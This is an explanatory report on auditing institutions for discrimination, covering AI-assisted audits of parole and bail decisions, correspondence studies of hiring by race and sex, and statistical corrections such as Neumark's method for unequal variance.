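# Using AI systems to audit human institutions for bias

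## What does it mean to audit an institution with an AI system?

An audit for bias checks whether an organisation, such as a police department, court, parole board or employer, treats comparable people differently because of race, sex or another legally protected trait. AI systems can help by going through more case files than a team of researchers could and by fitting a formula to thousands of past decisions. More often, audits that involve AI test the AI system itself, for example to find out whether software that ranks job applicants ranks women lower.

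A language model can be the subject of a bias audit or the tool used to conduct one. *AgentFairBench* (2026) summarises work by Jiafu An and colleagues, who tested language models on about 361,000 resumes with randomised identities and found systematic disparities, though not all in one direction. An auditor could instead use the same model to test an employer, by giving it ten years of the employer's real interview notes and having it mark every dismissive remark about a candidate. Any bias in the model would then be a fault in the measuring instrument. If the model rates the same sentence as more dismissive when the candidate has a woman's name, the auditor will wrongly attribute the model's bias to the employer. Such a result is an artifact, a pattern that comes from the instrument and not from the thing measured.

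*Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) calls this use of computing a "diagnostic" because it measures a social problem precisely, though measuring the problem won't necessarily solve it. A related paper, *Studying up*, argues that research on algorithmic fairness should turn to studying people who hold power, which anthropologists call "studying up."

A language model is a program that predicts text, typically the next word or fragment of a word. Its developers build it in two stages, and both matter to an auditor. In pre-training, they run the model over an enormous body of writing and adjust its internal numbers whenever it predicts badly. The resulting pre-trained model continues a passage roughly as its sources might have. Post-training, which some papers call alignment, then makes the model follow instructions and keep to norms, including norms about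 how to talk about race and sex. A model picks up the associations in people's writing during pre-training, and post-training may then remove, hide or overcorrect them. A model's polite answer is therefore weak evidence about the people whose writing it learned from.

### Two legal meanings of discrimination

American law recognizes two kinds of discrimination, and an audit that finds one has not necessarily found the other. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) explains that the motive need not be dislike. An employer who turns women away because customers prefer men commits disparate treatment, and so does one who relies on an accurate statistic that women leave the workforce more often.

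Disparate impact means an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group, regardless of intent. If a police department's running-speed requirement excludes far more women than men, the department must show a strong connection between running speed and the job. The Supreme Court set out this doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). It applies under some civil rights statutes but not under the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, which covers only disparate treatment. Its standing is also in dispute. *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (Kim and Eisler, 2026) reports that a Justice Department memo of June 2026 signalled an end to the federal executive's disparate impact claims, though a later administration could reverse it.

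Disparate treatment and disparate impact require different evidence. For disparate treatment, the auditor needs to know whether the decision would have changed had the person's race or sex been different. For disparate impact, the auditor needs to find a gap between groups and then judge whether anything legitimate explains it. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical method for this second question. The method would flag hiring that favours one group over similarly qualified members of another, even if nobody involved looked at group membership.

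### The Recon proposal

Most machine learning programs (programs that learn patterns from examples) in criminal law forecast what a suspect, defendant or prisoner will do. *The Recon Approach* (Bell, Hong and colleagues, 2021) proposes using machine learning to examine decisions by judges and parole commissioners instead. Legislators, oversight bodies, journalists and lawyers would use these tools, rather than the official deciding the case, and only after the decision had been made.

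Auditing an institution with an AI system can serve two functions. The first, reconnaissance, is the search for patterns across a whole set of decisions. In an audit of parole decisions, for example, a program reads the hearing transcripts and fills in a table with a row for each case, recording the conviction, the years served, the rehabilitation programmes completed and the outcome. Statistical models then show which factors are associated with parole being granted or denied. An auditor could use them to compare how Black candidates and others fare when crime, time served, age, education and prison misconduct are held constant.

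Reconsideration means picking out individual cases for a second look. In a hypothetical from Bell and colleagues, 90% of candidates who have served over 25 years, finished more than 15 programmes and kept a clean disciplinary record for five years get parole. The tool lists the other 10%, and a reviewer reads their files. Being listed doesn't prove that the denial was wrong, since the commissioner may have had a good reason specific to that case.

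People had done both reconnaissance and reconsideration by hand. David Baldus and his co-workers collected information from thousands of death penalty records and found that a death sentence was more likely when the victim was White than when the victim was Black. This reconnaissance led to decades of litigation and some new statutes. It also helped courts compare a given death sentence with the punishments in similar cases, which is close to reconsideration. The labour of extracting facts from prose limited such research, and Bell and colleagues, who began with California parole hearings, wanted a machine to do that work.

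They were asked more than once to drop reconnaissance and build only the tool that flags odd cases. They refused because such a tool compares each case with the usual pattern of decisions, so a bias that runs through all the decisions becomes part of its standard. Suppose that a board is less likely to parole Black candidates. A denial then fits the pattern better when the candidate is Black, so the tool is less likely to flag it. Fewer flags lead to fewer reversals, and because the tool learns from reversals, it becomes even less likely to flag such cases. This can happen even if nobody gives the tool the candidates' race.

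Bell and colleagues limit their proposal to decisions that meet three conditions. The decision must involve discretion, the records must contain more or less everything thought relevant to it, and it must be made slowly enough for review to help. The last condition rules out reconsidering a police officer's use of force, although an auditor could still study patterns in it afterwards. Bell and colleagues also propose checking the flagging tool by sending reviewers some cases at random. If those cases lead to more reversals than the flagged ones, the tool needs adjusting.

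The condition about records is harder to meet than it sounds. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail cases decided by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. For each magistrate, they generated all the simple decision trees (short chains of yes-or-no questions) that predicted the rulings about as well as any simple tree could. They then looked for rulings that every tree got wrong, which made up between 2% and 33% of a magistrate's cases. The team read the files for a sample of these rulings and traced every misprediction to an error in the data or a form, charges in other counties that were missing from the dataset, or a detail the magistrate had mentioned that the database had no column for.

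A second look at the strangest rulings found faults in the records. The unequal treatment showed in the overall pattern. Similar cases got similar outcomes 76% of the time when the same magistrate heard them, but only about 55% of the time when different magistrates did. Gaps in the files should lower both figures, so the difference between them is more informative than either figure alone. That difference is evidence of inconsistency, but not yet of bias against any group.

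### Algorithms as discrimination detectors

Questioning the commissioners under oath might not reveal whether they were biased. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that people accused of discrimination may lie, or may not know why they chose as they did, because much of human choice is automatic and people often construct their reasons afterwards. They give the example of a real estate firm that has hired fewer women than men. The plaintiff points out that she has more schooling than the men who were hired. The firm replies that it cares more about work experience, which the men had more of, and her lawyers call that a pretext. No manager admits to discriminating, and overheard remarks don't settle the question, so the court has to guess at the firm's real reasons.

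Kleinberg and colleagues then suppose that the firm had used an algorithm. Experts could change only an applicant's sex and see whether the score changes. Suppose it does not, so there is no disparate treatment. The experts could also check what the firm had told the algorithm to predict. Suppose the target was an employee's first-year sales, which disadvantages women, while two-year sales would not, and switching would cost the firm almost nothing. The firm would then struggle to defend the disparate impact. These checks are possible only if the firm has kept the training data and the rest of the record, which Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now.

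*Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2020), by the same four authors, returns to the argument. It claims that when an algorithm makes a decision, outsiders can probe that decision in ways that human judgement does not allow. This is narrower than the title, which suggests a tool for examining people. Kim and Eisler make the same case for today's AI, including language models, because algorithms behave consistently and anyone with access can rerun them. They compare two lawsuits. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court held that leaving decisions to thousands of individual managers was not a uniform enough practice to support a class action. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in 2025 called an AI screening system a "unified policy" and let a nationwide collective action go ahead. This contrast favours plaintiffs whose employer used software,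 but it does not help the people whom managers turned down.

The argument gives a reason to audit human beings but only part of the method. It explains why testimony is poor evidence and why an auditor should look at what people did. It also suggests training a model to imitate the managers' past decisions and then questioning the model. The answers describe the model, and they describe the managers only to the extent that the model had the managers' information and used it as they did. The Harris County files show how much of that information can be missing. Kim and Eisler rightly count consistency as a virtue in a defendant, but it is less clearly a virtue in a measuring device, which can be wrong in the same direction every time.

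Researchers can test employers for bias by sending matched applications to many of them and comparing the replies. This kind of field experiment, called an audit study, remains the standard against which to judge the AI instruments. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they write that experimenting with behaviour is impossible with humans, although it is true that nobody can rerun one manager's decision about one applicant with only the applicant's sex changed.

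### Claims about texts, beliefs and decisions

An audit can produce a claim about a text, about what some population believes, or about what an institution decides. Auditors can easily switch from one kind of claim to another without noticing.

Claims about texts are the easiest to support. One of the tools that Bell and colleagues describe found a hearing in which a parole commissioner called the candidate a "smart ass", and anyone can check this in the transcript. Claims about beliefs need more evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues cite the General Social Survey, in which 28% of white respondents said that it is okay to discriminate when selling a home. To estimate such a figure from a body of text, one would have to know who wrote it, how typical the writers were and whether they wrote what they thought. Claims about decisions concern what happened to people, for example that a parole board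 refused one group more often than another when their files were comparable.

One parole file shows why evidence about the text of decisions does not establish a claim about the decisions themselves. At one hearing, a commissioner denied parole, partly because, he stated, the candidate contested part of the offence. At a later hearing, a different commissioner granted parole and stated that the candidate did not contest it. According to Bell and colleagues, the candidate's account had not changed. They think it plausible that the first commissioner had already decided on other grounds and that this affected how he heard the account. A program that read thousands of such statements might correctly report that denials tend to mention a contested offence. But if commissioners had often decided on other grounds first, an auditor who took the stated reason for the cause would have the order backwards.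 If the real ground in some cases was the candidate's race, controlling for contested offences would hide the bias.

People's beliefs are also an unreliable guide to their decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues recount experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley in which people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present, but afterwards insisted that the others had made no difference. A survey of their opinions about helping would have missed the effect.

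### The four instruments

Researchers have used four kinds of AI instrument: word embeddings, language model outputs, classifiers of records, and predictive models of decisions. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, which a program learns from the words that appear near it, so the distances between lists show which words a body of text uses in similar contexts. To use language model outputs, researchers have a model complete sentences or judge imaginary people, and treat the answers as evidence about the people who wrote the training text. Classifiers label an institution's own records, for example as respectful or disrespectful, and the auditor compares the labels across groups. Predictive models forecast either what an official will decide or how a person will behave after release, and the auditor compares the forecasts with what officials did. *Man and machine* (2026),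 a review of AI and judicial decisions, describes a study that compared judges' decisions with a model's forecasts of crime and found that stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk, rather than starting with the riskiest defendants.

Embeddings and language model outputs are far removed from an institution's decisions, and they often start from text the institution didn't write. Classifiers and predictive models have the advantage of starting from the institution's own records, but their training still affects what they find. The tool that found the "smart ass" remark uses a language model to look for wording that is unusual in its context, and what counts as unusual depends on the text the model was trained on. Bell and colleagues say that the tool needs someone who knows parole hearings to separate the useful finds from the false leads. The tool might flag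 a long, blunt discussion of a killing, for instance, because it is unusual in ordinary English, even though it is routine at a parole hearing.

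## How do audit and correspondence studies detect discrimination?

In an audit study, matched applicants differ in one trait, such as race. They may be testers who apply in person or, in a correspondence study, invented people who apply in writing.

### From activists to online application forms

*Audit Studies* (Gaddis, 2018) recounts how activists and private organisations began sending out testers in the 1940s and 1950s, with some help from academics. Statutes did not yet protect civil rights, and the tests were meant to make the public aware of discrimination. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Balakrishnan, 2022) summarises a history by Briana Vecchione, Solon Barocas and Karen Levy, in which communities organised the tests themselves and researchers supported them.

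The first large published study came from England in the late 1960s. Parliament had passed a Race Relations Act in 1965 that left out jobs and housing, and the board that handled complaints commissioned a study of both. William Wentworth Daniel and his team doubted that interviews would give an accurate picture, so they sent testers in threes, usually a white English person, a white immigrant and a Black person, to ask about the same home, job or service. Black and immigrant testers consistently fared worse than white English testers, and the results contributed to a 1968 act that covered jobs and housing.

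In 1969 two British researchers, Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke, ran the first correspondence study. They chose white-collar jobs because people normally applied for them by post. They sent 256 applications to 128 employers and took care that even the handwriting gave neither applicant an advantage.

American researchers mostly kept using live testers for the next three decades. In 1977, the federal housing department paid for 3,264 paired tests in 40 metropolitan areas. In 1989 and 1990, the Urban Institute, a research organisation, sent pairs of testers, first Hispanic and white, then Black and white, to apply for several hundred entry-level jobs. Unlike invented applicants, live testers can be interviewed and offered a job. But they need training and pay, and most researchers switched to correspondence studies when applications moved online in the 2000s.

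### Why researchers randomise

A researcher could instead run a regression on an employer's real records. This statistical method estimates how callbacks vary with race when schooling, experience and other recorded facts are held constant. The researcher then attributes any remaining gap to discrimination. Gaddis explains that this is unreliable because something missing from the records may differ between racial groups and also affect callbacks.

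The size of the error is easy to write down. Suppose that being Black changes the chance of a callback by β, that a good reference raises it by γ, and that the records leave references out. If the share of applicants with good references differs between Black and white applicants by δ, a regression on race alone estimates

β + γδ

instead of β. With β = 0, γ = 20 percentage points and δ = −0.1, the regression gives a gap of two points at an employer who ignores race entirely. The error can also run the other way and hide real discrimination.

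Random assignment makes δ zero on average, for references and for every other characteristic, including those nobody thought to measure. Let Y(w) be the response an employer would give to an application with a distinctively white name (1 for a callback, 0 for none), and Y(b) the response to the same application with a distinctively Black name. The estimand, the quantity the study estimates, is the average of Y(w) − Y(b) over the jobs and applications in the study. Nobody can observe both responses to one application. But if a coin toss decides which name goes on each application, the white-named and Black-named applications are each a random sample of all the applications. The difference between their callback rates, which this report calls the callback gap, is then an unbiased estimate of the estimand.

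The study estimates the effect of the signal, here a name, on one response. Such an effect is disparate treatment, whatever the employer's motive.

### The design, step by step

The largest American example is *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022). The researchers started with the Fortune 500, a list of the biggest American companies, and kept 108 employers that regularly posted entry-level jobs in many places on websites the team could use. They aimed to sample 125 vacancies from each employer, each in a different county, so that a single biased manager could not determine the result.

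The team then created fictitious applicants, giving each a local high school, two or three earlier jobs with nearby employers, an address and a resume layout, all chosen at random. About half had a two-year college degree. If an employer required a personality test, the applicant passed it.

The team counted a first name as distinctive if more than 90% of the people who had it were of one race, and used 19 first names for each combination of race and sex. They sent applications in pairs, randomly assigning a Black name to one and a white name to the other. They planned to send four pairs to each vacancy, usually a day or two apart to avoid suspicion. Student volunteers filled in most of the forms in the first round, and the team later wrote software to fill them in at roughly human speed.

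To trace the replies, the team gave applicants to the same company different phone numbers and email addresses. They counted any voicemail, email or text message from the employer within 30 days as a contact, and compared the contact rates of the two groups.

Each resume in a pair had its own school and work history. One was often a little better, but the better one was equally likely to have the Black name or the white name, so the differences cancel out over thousands of pairs. Some researchers instead send each employer only one application, with a randomly chosen name. This makes employers less likely to discover the study, though pairs can have statistical advantages.

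### A worked example with pairs

Suppose researchers send one pair of applications to each of 250 employers, with these results:

| | Black-named applicant called | Black-named applicant not called |
|---|---|---|
| **White-named applicant called** | 20 | 20 |
| **White-named applicant not called** | 10 | 200 |

The callback rate is 40 in 250 (16%) for white names and 30 in 250 (12%) for Black names, a gap of 4 percentage points. Because 220 employers treated both applicants alike, the gap comes entirely from the 30 discordant pairs, in which only one applicant got a call. The white applicant got the call in 20 of these pairs and the Black applicant in 10, so the gap is (20 − 10) / 250, or 4 percentage points.

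If names made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test asks whether the split is too uneven for that. With *b* pairs favouring one group and *c* favouring the other, the statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 would turn up by chance less than 5% of the time. Here it is 9² / 30 = 2.7. White names got a third more callbacks, and the result is still inconclusive.

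A larger sample with a similar split produces a very different result. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran 24,024 pairs with the language model GPT-3.5-turbo in the employer's place. In 953 pairs, only the white-named candidate advanced, and in 443, only the Black-named one did. The gap is 510 / 24,024, or 2.12 points, and McNemar's statistic is 509² / 1,396, about 186. McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but four pairs shared each job posting, so they also resampled whole postings, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points for the gap.

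The test cannot show whether any one employer discriminated. In the invented example, 20 employers called only the white-named applicant and 10 called only the other applicant. Some of the 20 may have preferred the white-named applicant's resume for reasons other than the name. The excess of 10 is evidence about the employers as a group.

### What the main studies found

Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan made the method famous in 2004 with *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* They sent nearly 5,000 resumes to over 1,300 employers who had advertised jobs in Boston and Chicago newspapers. About 9.7% of the applications with white-sounding names got a callback, compared with about 6.5% of those with Black-sounding names, so white names got about 50% more callbacks. Balakrishnan mistakenly writes that Black applicants were 50% less likely to get a callback, when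 they were about a third less likely.

Kline and colleagues sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 jobs between October 2019 and April 2021, with a break of several months early in the pandemic. Employers contacted 25.1% of white-named applicants and 23.0% of Black-named ones. The raw gap was 2.0 percentage points, or 2.1 after adjusting for the applicants' other traits, the region and the round of the experiment. The adjusted gap has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 0.17 points.

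Later papers sometimes quote a smaller gap than the 2.1 points found in the experiment as a whole. Gao and colleagues give 1.6 points and describe it as the gap within the same employer and occupation. That description doesn't fit the 2022 paper, whose model with a separate term for each employer and each job title has an average gap of 1.96 points. These controls could not change the result much, because nearly every vacancy received equal numbers of Black and white names. The paper does have figures near 1.6, but for other quantities. One is the gap for a baseline applicant, who is a man under 40 with no college degree and no student club or pronouns on his resume. Another is the average across firms in an alternative statistical model that allows some firms to favour Black applicants.

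A gap can look large or small depending on whether it is expressed in percentage points or as a ratio. The newer study's 2.1-point gap is 9% of its Black contact rate, compared with 50% in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study. The two gaps are much closer in points, and the ratios differ mostly because the newer study's contact rate was far higher. Two studies from the years between, which Kline and colleagues cite, found gaps of 2.6 and 2.4 points, or 17% and 23% of the Black rate. The fall from 50% to 9% is therefore not a reliable measure of how far discrimination has declined. The employers also differed, and very large firms may discriminate less than small ones.

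Meta-analyses pool the results of many experiments, which gives steadier estimates than a single experiment. Lincoln Quillian and colleagues (2017) found that white applicants in American studies since 1989 received 36% more callbacks than Black applicants on average, with no sign that the gap had shrunk over time.

Sex discrimination runs in opposite directions in different jobs, so averaging across jobs can obscure it. Michael Schaerer and colleagues (2023) pooled 85 field experiments from 1976 to 2020 and found that discrimination against women in mixed and typically male jobs had disappeared by about 2009 and if anything slightly reversed, while discrimination against men in typically female jobs had stayed about the same. Louis Lippens, Axana Vermeiren and Stijn Baert (2023) combined nearly all the correspondence experiments published between 2005 and 2020 and found that discrimination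 against applicants with disabilities was at least as severe as discrimination by race or ethnicity.

Kline and colleagues also found that the average difference between men and women was almost exactly zero. But the gap varied considerably between companies, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2.7 points. Because some employers favoured men and others favoured women, an auditor who looked only at the overall average would have reported equal treatment. The preference for women was clearest in clothing shops.

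### Which employers discriminate?

Earlier correspondence studies usually sent a few applications to each of many employers, which is enough to estimate an average for a labour market but not to judge any one company. Kline and colleagues sent up to 1,000 applications to each company, but the estimates for single firms are still noisy. If every firm had a true gap of two points, the estimates would still scatter around two, and the firm with the largest estimate would look like the worst offender by chance.

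They first worked out how much of the variation between firms was real by taking the variance of the firms' estimated gaps and subtracting the part that chance alone would produce, which they knew from the standard errors. The remainder implies a standard deviation of about 1.9 points in the true racial gaps, nearly as large as the average gap.

They could then pull each firm's estimate towards the average, and pull harder where the estimate was noisier. The simple version of this method, known as shrinkage, is

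adjusted gap = w × (firm's estimate) + (1 − w) × (average of all firms), where w = V / (V + s²)

Here V is the variance of the true gaps and s is the firm's standard error. One company in the car sales and services industry had an estimated gap of 6.1 points with a standard error of 2.4. V is about 3.4, so w is 3.4 / (3.4 + 5.8), or 0.37, and the adjusted gap is about 3.5 points.

This formula works best if the true gaps follow a bell curve, but most firms have small gaps and a few have very large ones. Kline and colleagues therefore estimated the shape of the whole distribution and used that instead, a method called empirical Bayes. It makes little difference for the company above, whose gap becomes 3.7 points. It matters more for the worst firm, also in car sales and services, which has an estimated gap of 9.5 points with a standard error of 2.0. The simple formula would cut that estimate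 to about 5.5 points, while empirical Bayes cuts it only to 8.4, because gaps that large are plausible in a distribution with a long tail.

By this estimate, the 20% of firms that discriminated most accounted for 46% of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and the 20% that discriminated least accounted for under 5%. The pattern was also fairly stable, as predictions from the first three rounds of the experiment correlated at about 0.7 with the firms' true gaps in the last two, after correction for noise.

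When 108 firms are tested, some will appear to discriminate by luck. To decide which firms actually do, Kline and colleagues first estimated how many might have no gap. A firm with no gap is equally likely to get any p-value between 0 and 1 (the p-value is the chance of a result at least that extreme if there is no discrimination), so 45% of such firms should have p-values above 0.55. About 19 firms did, which implies that at most 42 of the 108 had no gap. Among 42 such firms, about one would get a p-value of 0.0257 or lower by chance. Twenty-three firms had p-values that low, so roughly one of them, or just under 5%, should be wrongly identified as discriminating.

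Those 23 firms accounted for nearly 40% of the lost contacts. Six of them were among the study's eight car sales and services companies, and eight of the 23 held federal contracts. The same procedure flagged only one firm for sex discrimination, a clothing retailer that favoured women. Discrimination by sex was rarer across firms, so a suspicious result for any one firm was more likely to be due to chance.

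Two years later the same team published the companies' names in *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024), which graded 97 of the employers. The grading method gave putting two firms in the wrong order four times the weight of putting them in the right order. For a single pair of firms, this means giving different grades only when there is at least an 80% chance that one discriminates more than the other. The data supported three grades. White applicants got 24% more contacts than Black applicants at firms with the worst grade and 3% more at those with the best, but only two firms received the worst grade. When the team also took each firm's industry into account, they could support four grades, and nine firms received the worst.

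## What can make an audit study give the wrong answer?

Because a random draw decides which name goes on which application, a callback gap too large to be chance must come from the names. Auditors usually want to claim more, for instance that employers value Black applicants less, or that real job seekers face the same treatment. Randomisation alone doesn't support either claim, and critics have found several ways both can be wrong.

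### Unequal variance

The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised the most troubling objection in 1993, and it applies even to a well-run correspondence study. An employer calls back applicants who seem likely to pass some threshold of quality, but a resume shows only part of an applicant's quality, and the employer has to guess the rest. If employers believe that Black and white applicants are equally good on average but that the hidden part varies more in one group, they can call back the two groups at different rates even if they have nothing against either.

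Let quality follow a bell curve with the same mean in both groups, and a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 1.25 in group B. The share of a group that passes a threshold *t* units above the mean is

1 − Φ(t / σ)

where σ is the group's standard deviation and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| | Group A (σ = 1) | Group B (σ = 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold one unit above the mean** | 15.9% | 21.2% |
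| **Threshold one unit below the mean** | 84.1% | 78.8% |

The higher threshold is one standard deviation above the mean for group A but only 0.8 for group B, so more of group B clears it. More of group B also falls below the lower threshold, because its spread is wider. The gap is 5.3 percentage points in each case but in opposite directions, even though the employer hasn't discriminated in either.

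Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, traces the problem to the resumes. Researchers usually give their invented applicants similar qualifications, so they are all about the same distance from the threshold, while real applicants range from weak to strong. A gap caused by unequal variance therefore depends on how strong the researchers made the resumes, and could reverse if they made them stronger.

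In this model, a callback rate below 50% means the resumes fall short of the threshold, and the more variable group then gets more callbacks. Employers called back roughly 10% of white-named applicants in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study and 25% in Kline and colleagues' study. At such rates, unequal variance could create a false gap against Black applicants only if employers thought white applicants varied more. Heckman suggested that this might explain the results of audit studies. Early economic models of discrimination treated it as more plausible that employers think Black applicants vary more, in which case the published gaps are too small.

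### Neumark's correction

Neumark's solution requires resumes of differing quality. An extra qualification brings an applicant closer to the threshold. That step is smaller, in standard deviations, for the group with the wider spread, so its callbacks respond less. The difference in response gives the ratio of the two spreads.

This example uses the more demanding job again, but some of the resumes now have an extra qualification worth half a unit. In the last column below, the employer also discriminates by marking group B down a quarter of a unit.

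| | Group A | Group B, no penalty | Group B, penalty of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain resume** | 15.9% | 21.2% | 15.9% |
| **Resume with the qualification** | 30.9% | 34.5% | 27.4% |

An auditor can convert each callback rate into a distance from the threshold. For group A, the qualification cuts the distance from 1 standard deviation to 0.5. If group B faces no penalty, the qualification cuts its distance from 0.8 of its own standard deviations to 0.4. The reductions are 0.5 and 0.4, so group B's standard deviation must be 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25 times group A's. On the plain resume, group B is then 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 group A standard deviation from the threshold, the same as group A, and the auditor correctly finds no penalty.

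In the last column the distances are 1 and 0.6. The step is again 0.4, but the plain resume is now 1 × 1.25 = 1.25 units from the threshold, 0.25 units further than group A's. An auditor who sent only plain resumes would have seen identical callback rates and missed the discrimination.

All this assumes that a qualification adds the same amount of perceived quality in both groups. Much depends on that assumption in Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, where better resumes raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. If Neumark's assumption holds, the smaller increase means that employers were less sure about Black applicants, which helped those applicants slightly because callbacks were rare. The penalty for race itself would then be larger than the raw gap of 3 points. He estimates it at 5.4 to 8.6 points, depending on which applicants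 and controls he includes. These four estimates are rough, since only one is significantly different from zero at the 5% level, and the estimated difference in spread never is. All four penalty estimates are significant at that level when he keeps only the qualifications that best fit his assumption.

The same figures could also mean that employers gave Black applicants less credit for the same achievements. That would be discrimination too, but it would break the assumption. Neumark's test for this is that if only the spreads differ, the effect of every qualification should be weaker for Black applicants by the same ratio. The data did not contradict this, but an employer who distrusted all of a Black applicant's credentials equally would produce the same pattern. Neumark thinks equal discounts are unlikely when a study has many qualifications, but they seem more plausible if the distrust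 is general. He simulated one violation of the assumption, and the method still found no discrimination where there was none. Where there was discrimination, it got the direction right but the size wrong.

Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied the correction to the ten studies they could find with suitable data, all of which had reported discrimination. The four housing studies, from Sweden, Spain and the United States, still showed discrimination after the correction. In the six labour market studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. One of these was an odd result from Canada, where employers had appeared to discriminate against British immigrants.

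An estimate that loses significance after the correction is weaker evidence against the original finding than one that changes sign, because the correction needs a lot of data. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, it made the standard error of the race effect about six times larger. Neumark and Rich's result is a stronger reason to vary the quality of resumes in every new study than to think that the old studies found discrimination that was not there.

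Whether a gap due to variance counts as discrimination is also debatable. Neumark writes that, as far as he knows, legal scholars have not treated it that way. But disparate treatment includes relying on accurate statistics about a group, and an employer who passes over Black applicants because he thinks they are harder to predict is relying on such a statistic. Neumark's better argument is that this part of the gap reflects the researchers' choice of resumes, so it may not carry over to real applicants.

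### What employers read into a name

Correspondence studies usually signal race through names, and employers may miss the signal. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked 7,881 people in an online survey which race they associated with various names. He chose the names from New York birth records, which also list the mother's education. For both DaQuan and Jabari, about 92% of the boys given the name have Black mothers, but only 13% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had any college education, compared with 57% for Jabari. Respondents recognised Black names as Black 91.8% of the time when the names were typical of the least educated mothers, and 59.5% when they were typical of the most educated.

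An audit study understates discrimination when employers miss the signal of an applicant's race. If 60% of employers read a name as Black and the rest read it as white, a true gap of 5 points will be measured as 3. Gaddis describes three teams who tested employers' views of for-profit colleges at about the same time and reached quite different conclusions about race. One team, which signalled Black applicants with generic or white first names and Black surnames, found no racial discrimination. In Gaddis's survey, respondents took people with names of this kind to be white 68% of the time.

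An auditor who wants to signal race clearly will prefer names like DaShawn and Tanisha, but these may also suggest a lower social class. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) pooled five surveys with 11,530 respondents. They guessed that people with Black names had less education and lower incomes than people with white names. In one survey, respondents knew each person's education and still placed those with Black names in a lower class. The difference was much smaller when the person had an Ivy League degree.

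Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* reported little evidence that employers were inferring class from the names. The surveys show that people who are asked to guess a stranger's class will use the name. This does not refute the study's result, because a recruiter with a full resume has less need to guess.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give the problem a general form. Survey researchers often describe an imaginary case, change one detail and compare people's answers. The comparison isolates that detail only if changing it leaves people's beliefs about everything else alone, a condition they call information equivalence. If Z is the detail, with values 0 and 1, and B(Z) is what a person then believes about the background, the condition is

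B(1) = B(0) for every person.

Describing a country as a democracy breaks the condition, because it also makes people think the country is more likely to be in Europe. Dafoe and colleagues recommend placebo tests, which ask people about background facts that should not have changed. They also tested remedies. Asking people to think about the case in the abstract did not help. Stating the background details evened out beliefs about those details and closely related ones, but not about others.

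A resume states an applicant's schooling and work history, so correspondence studies already have some of this protection. The Ivy League result suggests that the protection works best when the information is striking. Auditors can't ask the employers they are testing placebo questions without revealing the study, so they have to ask other people, who may interpret names differently.

Whether a name's class associations undermine a finding of racial bias depends on why the employer reacts to them. An employer who assumes that Lakisha is poor because she is Black has treated her differently because of race, but one who dislikes any name he thinks lower-class, and would reject a white applicant for it too, has not. Researchers could separate the two by adding white names with lower-class associations, but people often don't recognize such names as white. Cheyanne is typical of the names less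 educated white mothers choose, yet respondents identified it as white only 56% of the time, even with a white surname.

### After the callback

A correspondence study ends when the employer replies, so it cannot detect discrimination in interviews, job offers and pay. Studies using live testers can follow the hiring process further. Gaddis recounts that in the Urban Institute's 1990 study of Chicago and Washington, employers favoured white testers when accepting applications, inviting people to interview and offering jobs. They also steered Black testers towards worse jobs than the one advertised, and gave white testers shorter waits and more compliments.

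An audit that measures only callbacks can miss much of the discrimination in hiring. Lincoln Quillian, John Lee and Mariana Oliver (2020) collected 12 field experiments that followed applicants all the way to job offers. Applicants from the majority group received 53% more callbacks than comparable minority applicants, but 145% more offers. Employers' discrimination before the callback was only weakly related to their discrimination after it, so a small callback gap is poor evidence that the rest of an employer's hiring is fair.

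Using live testers brings back the problems that paper applicants were supposed to solve. As Neumark recounts, the Urban Institute's trainers told testers about "the pervasive problem of discrimination", and Heckman and Siegelman suspected that this led some testers to unconsciously behave in ways that produced it. Small differences between two testers also matter more once the researchers have matched them on everything else, because an employer choosing between two people with the same education and experience may well decide based on charm.

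### Invented applicants and real ones

Most Black Americans do not have distinctively Black names. Gaddis found that only 18.9% of Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012 had a first name that Black mothers chose more often than white mothers did. Names popular with Black mothers included Anthony, Ashley and Joshua. A name-based study measures only what happens to applicants whose names reveal their race on paper. A Black applicant named Anthony may avoid discrimination when his application is first read but face it at the interview.

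Matching two applicants' resumes can make one of them look suspicious. If researchers give a 60-year-old the same few years of experience as a 25-year-old, the employer will wonder what the older applicant did with the other decades. Neumark singles out studies of age discrimination for this reason.

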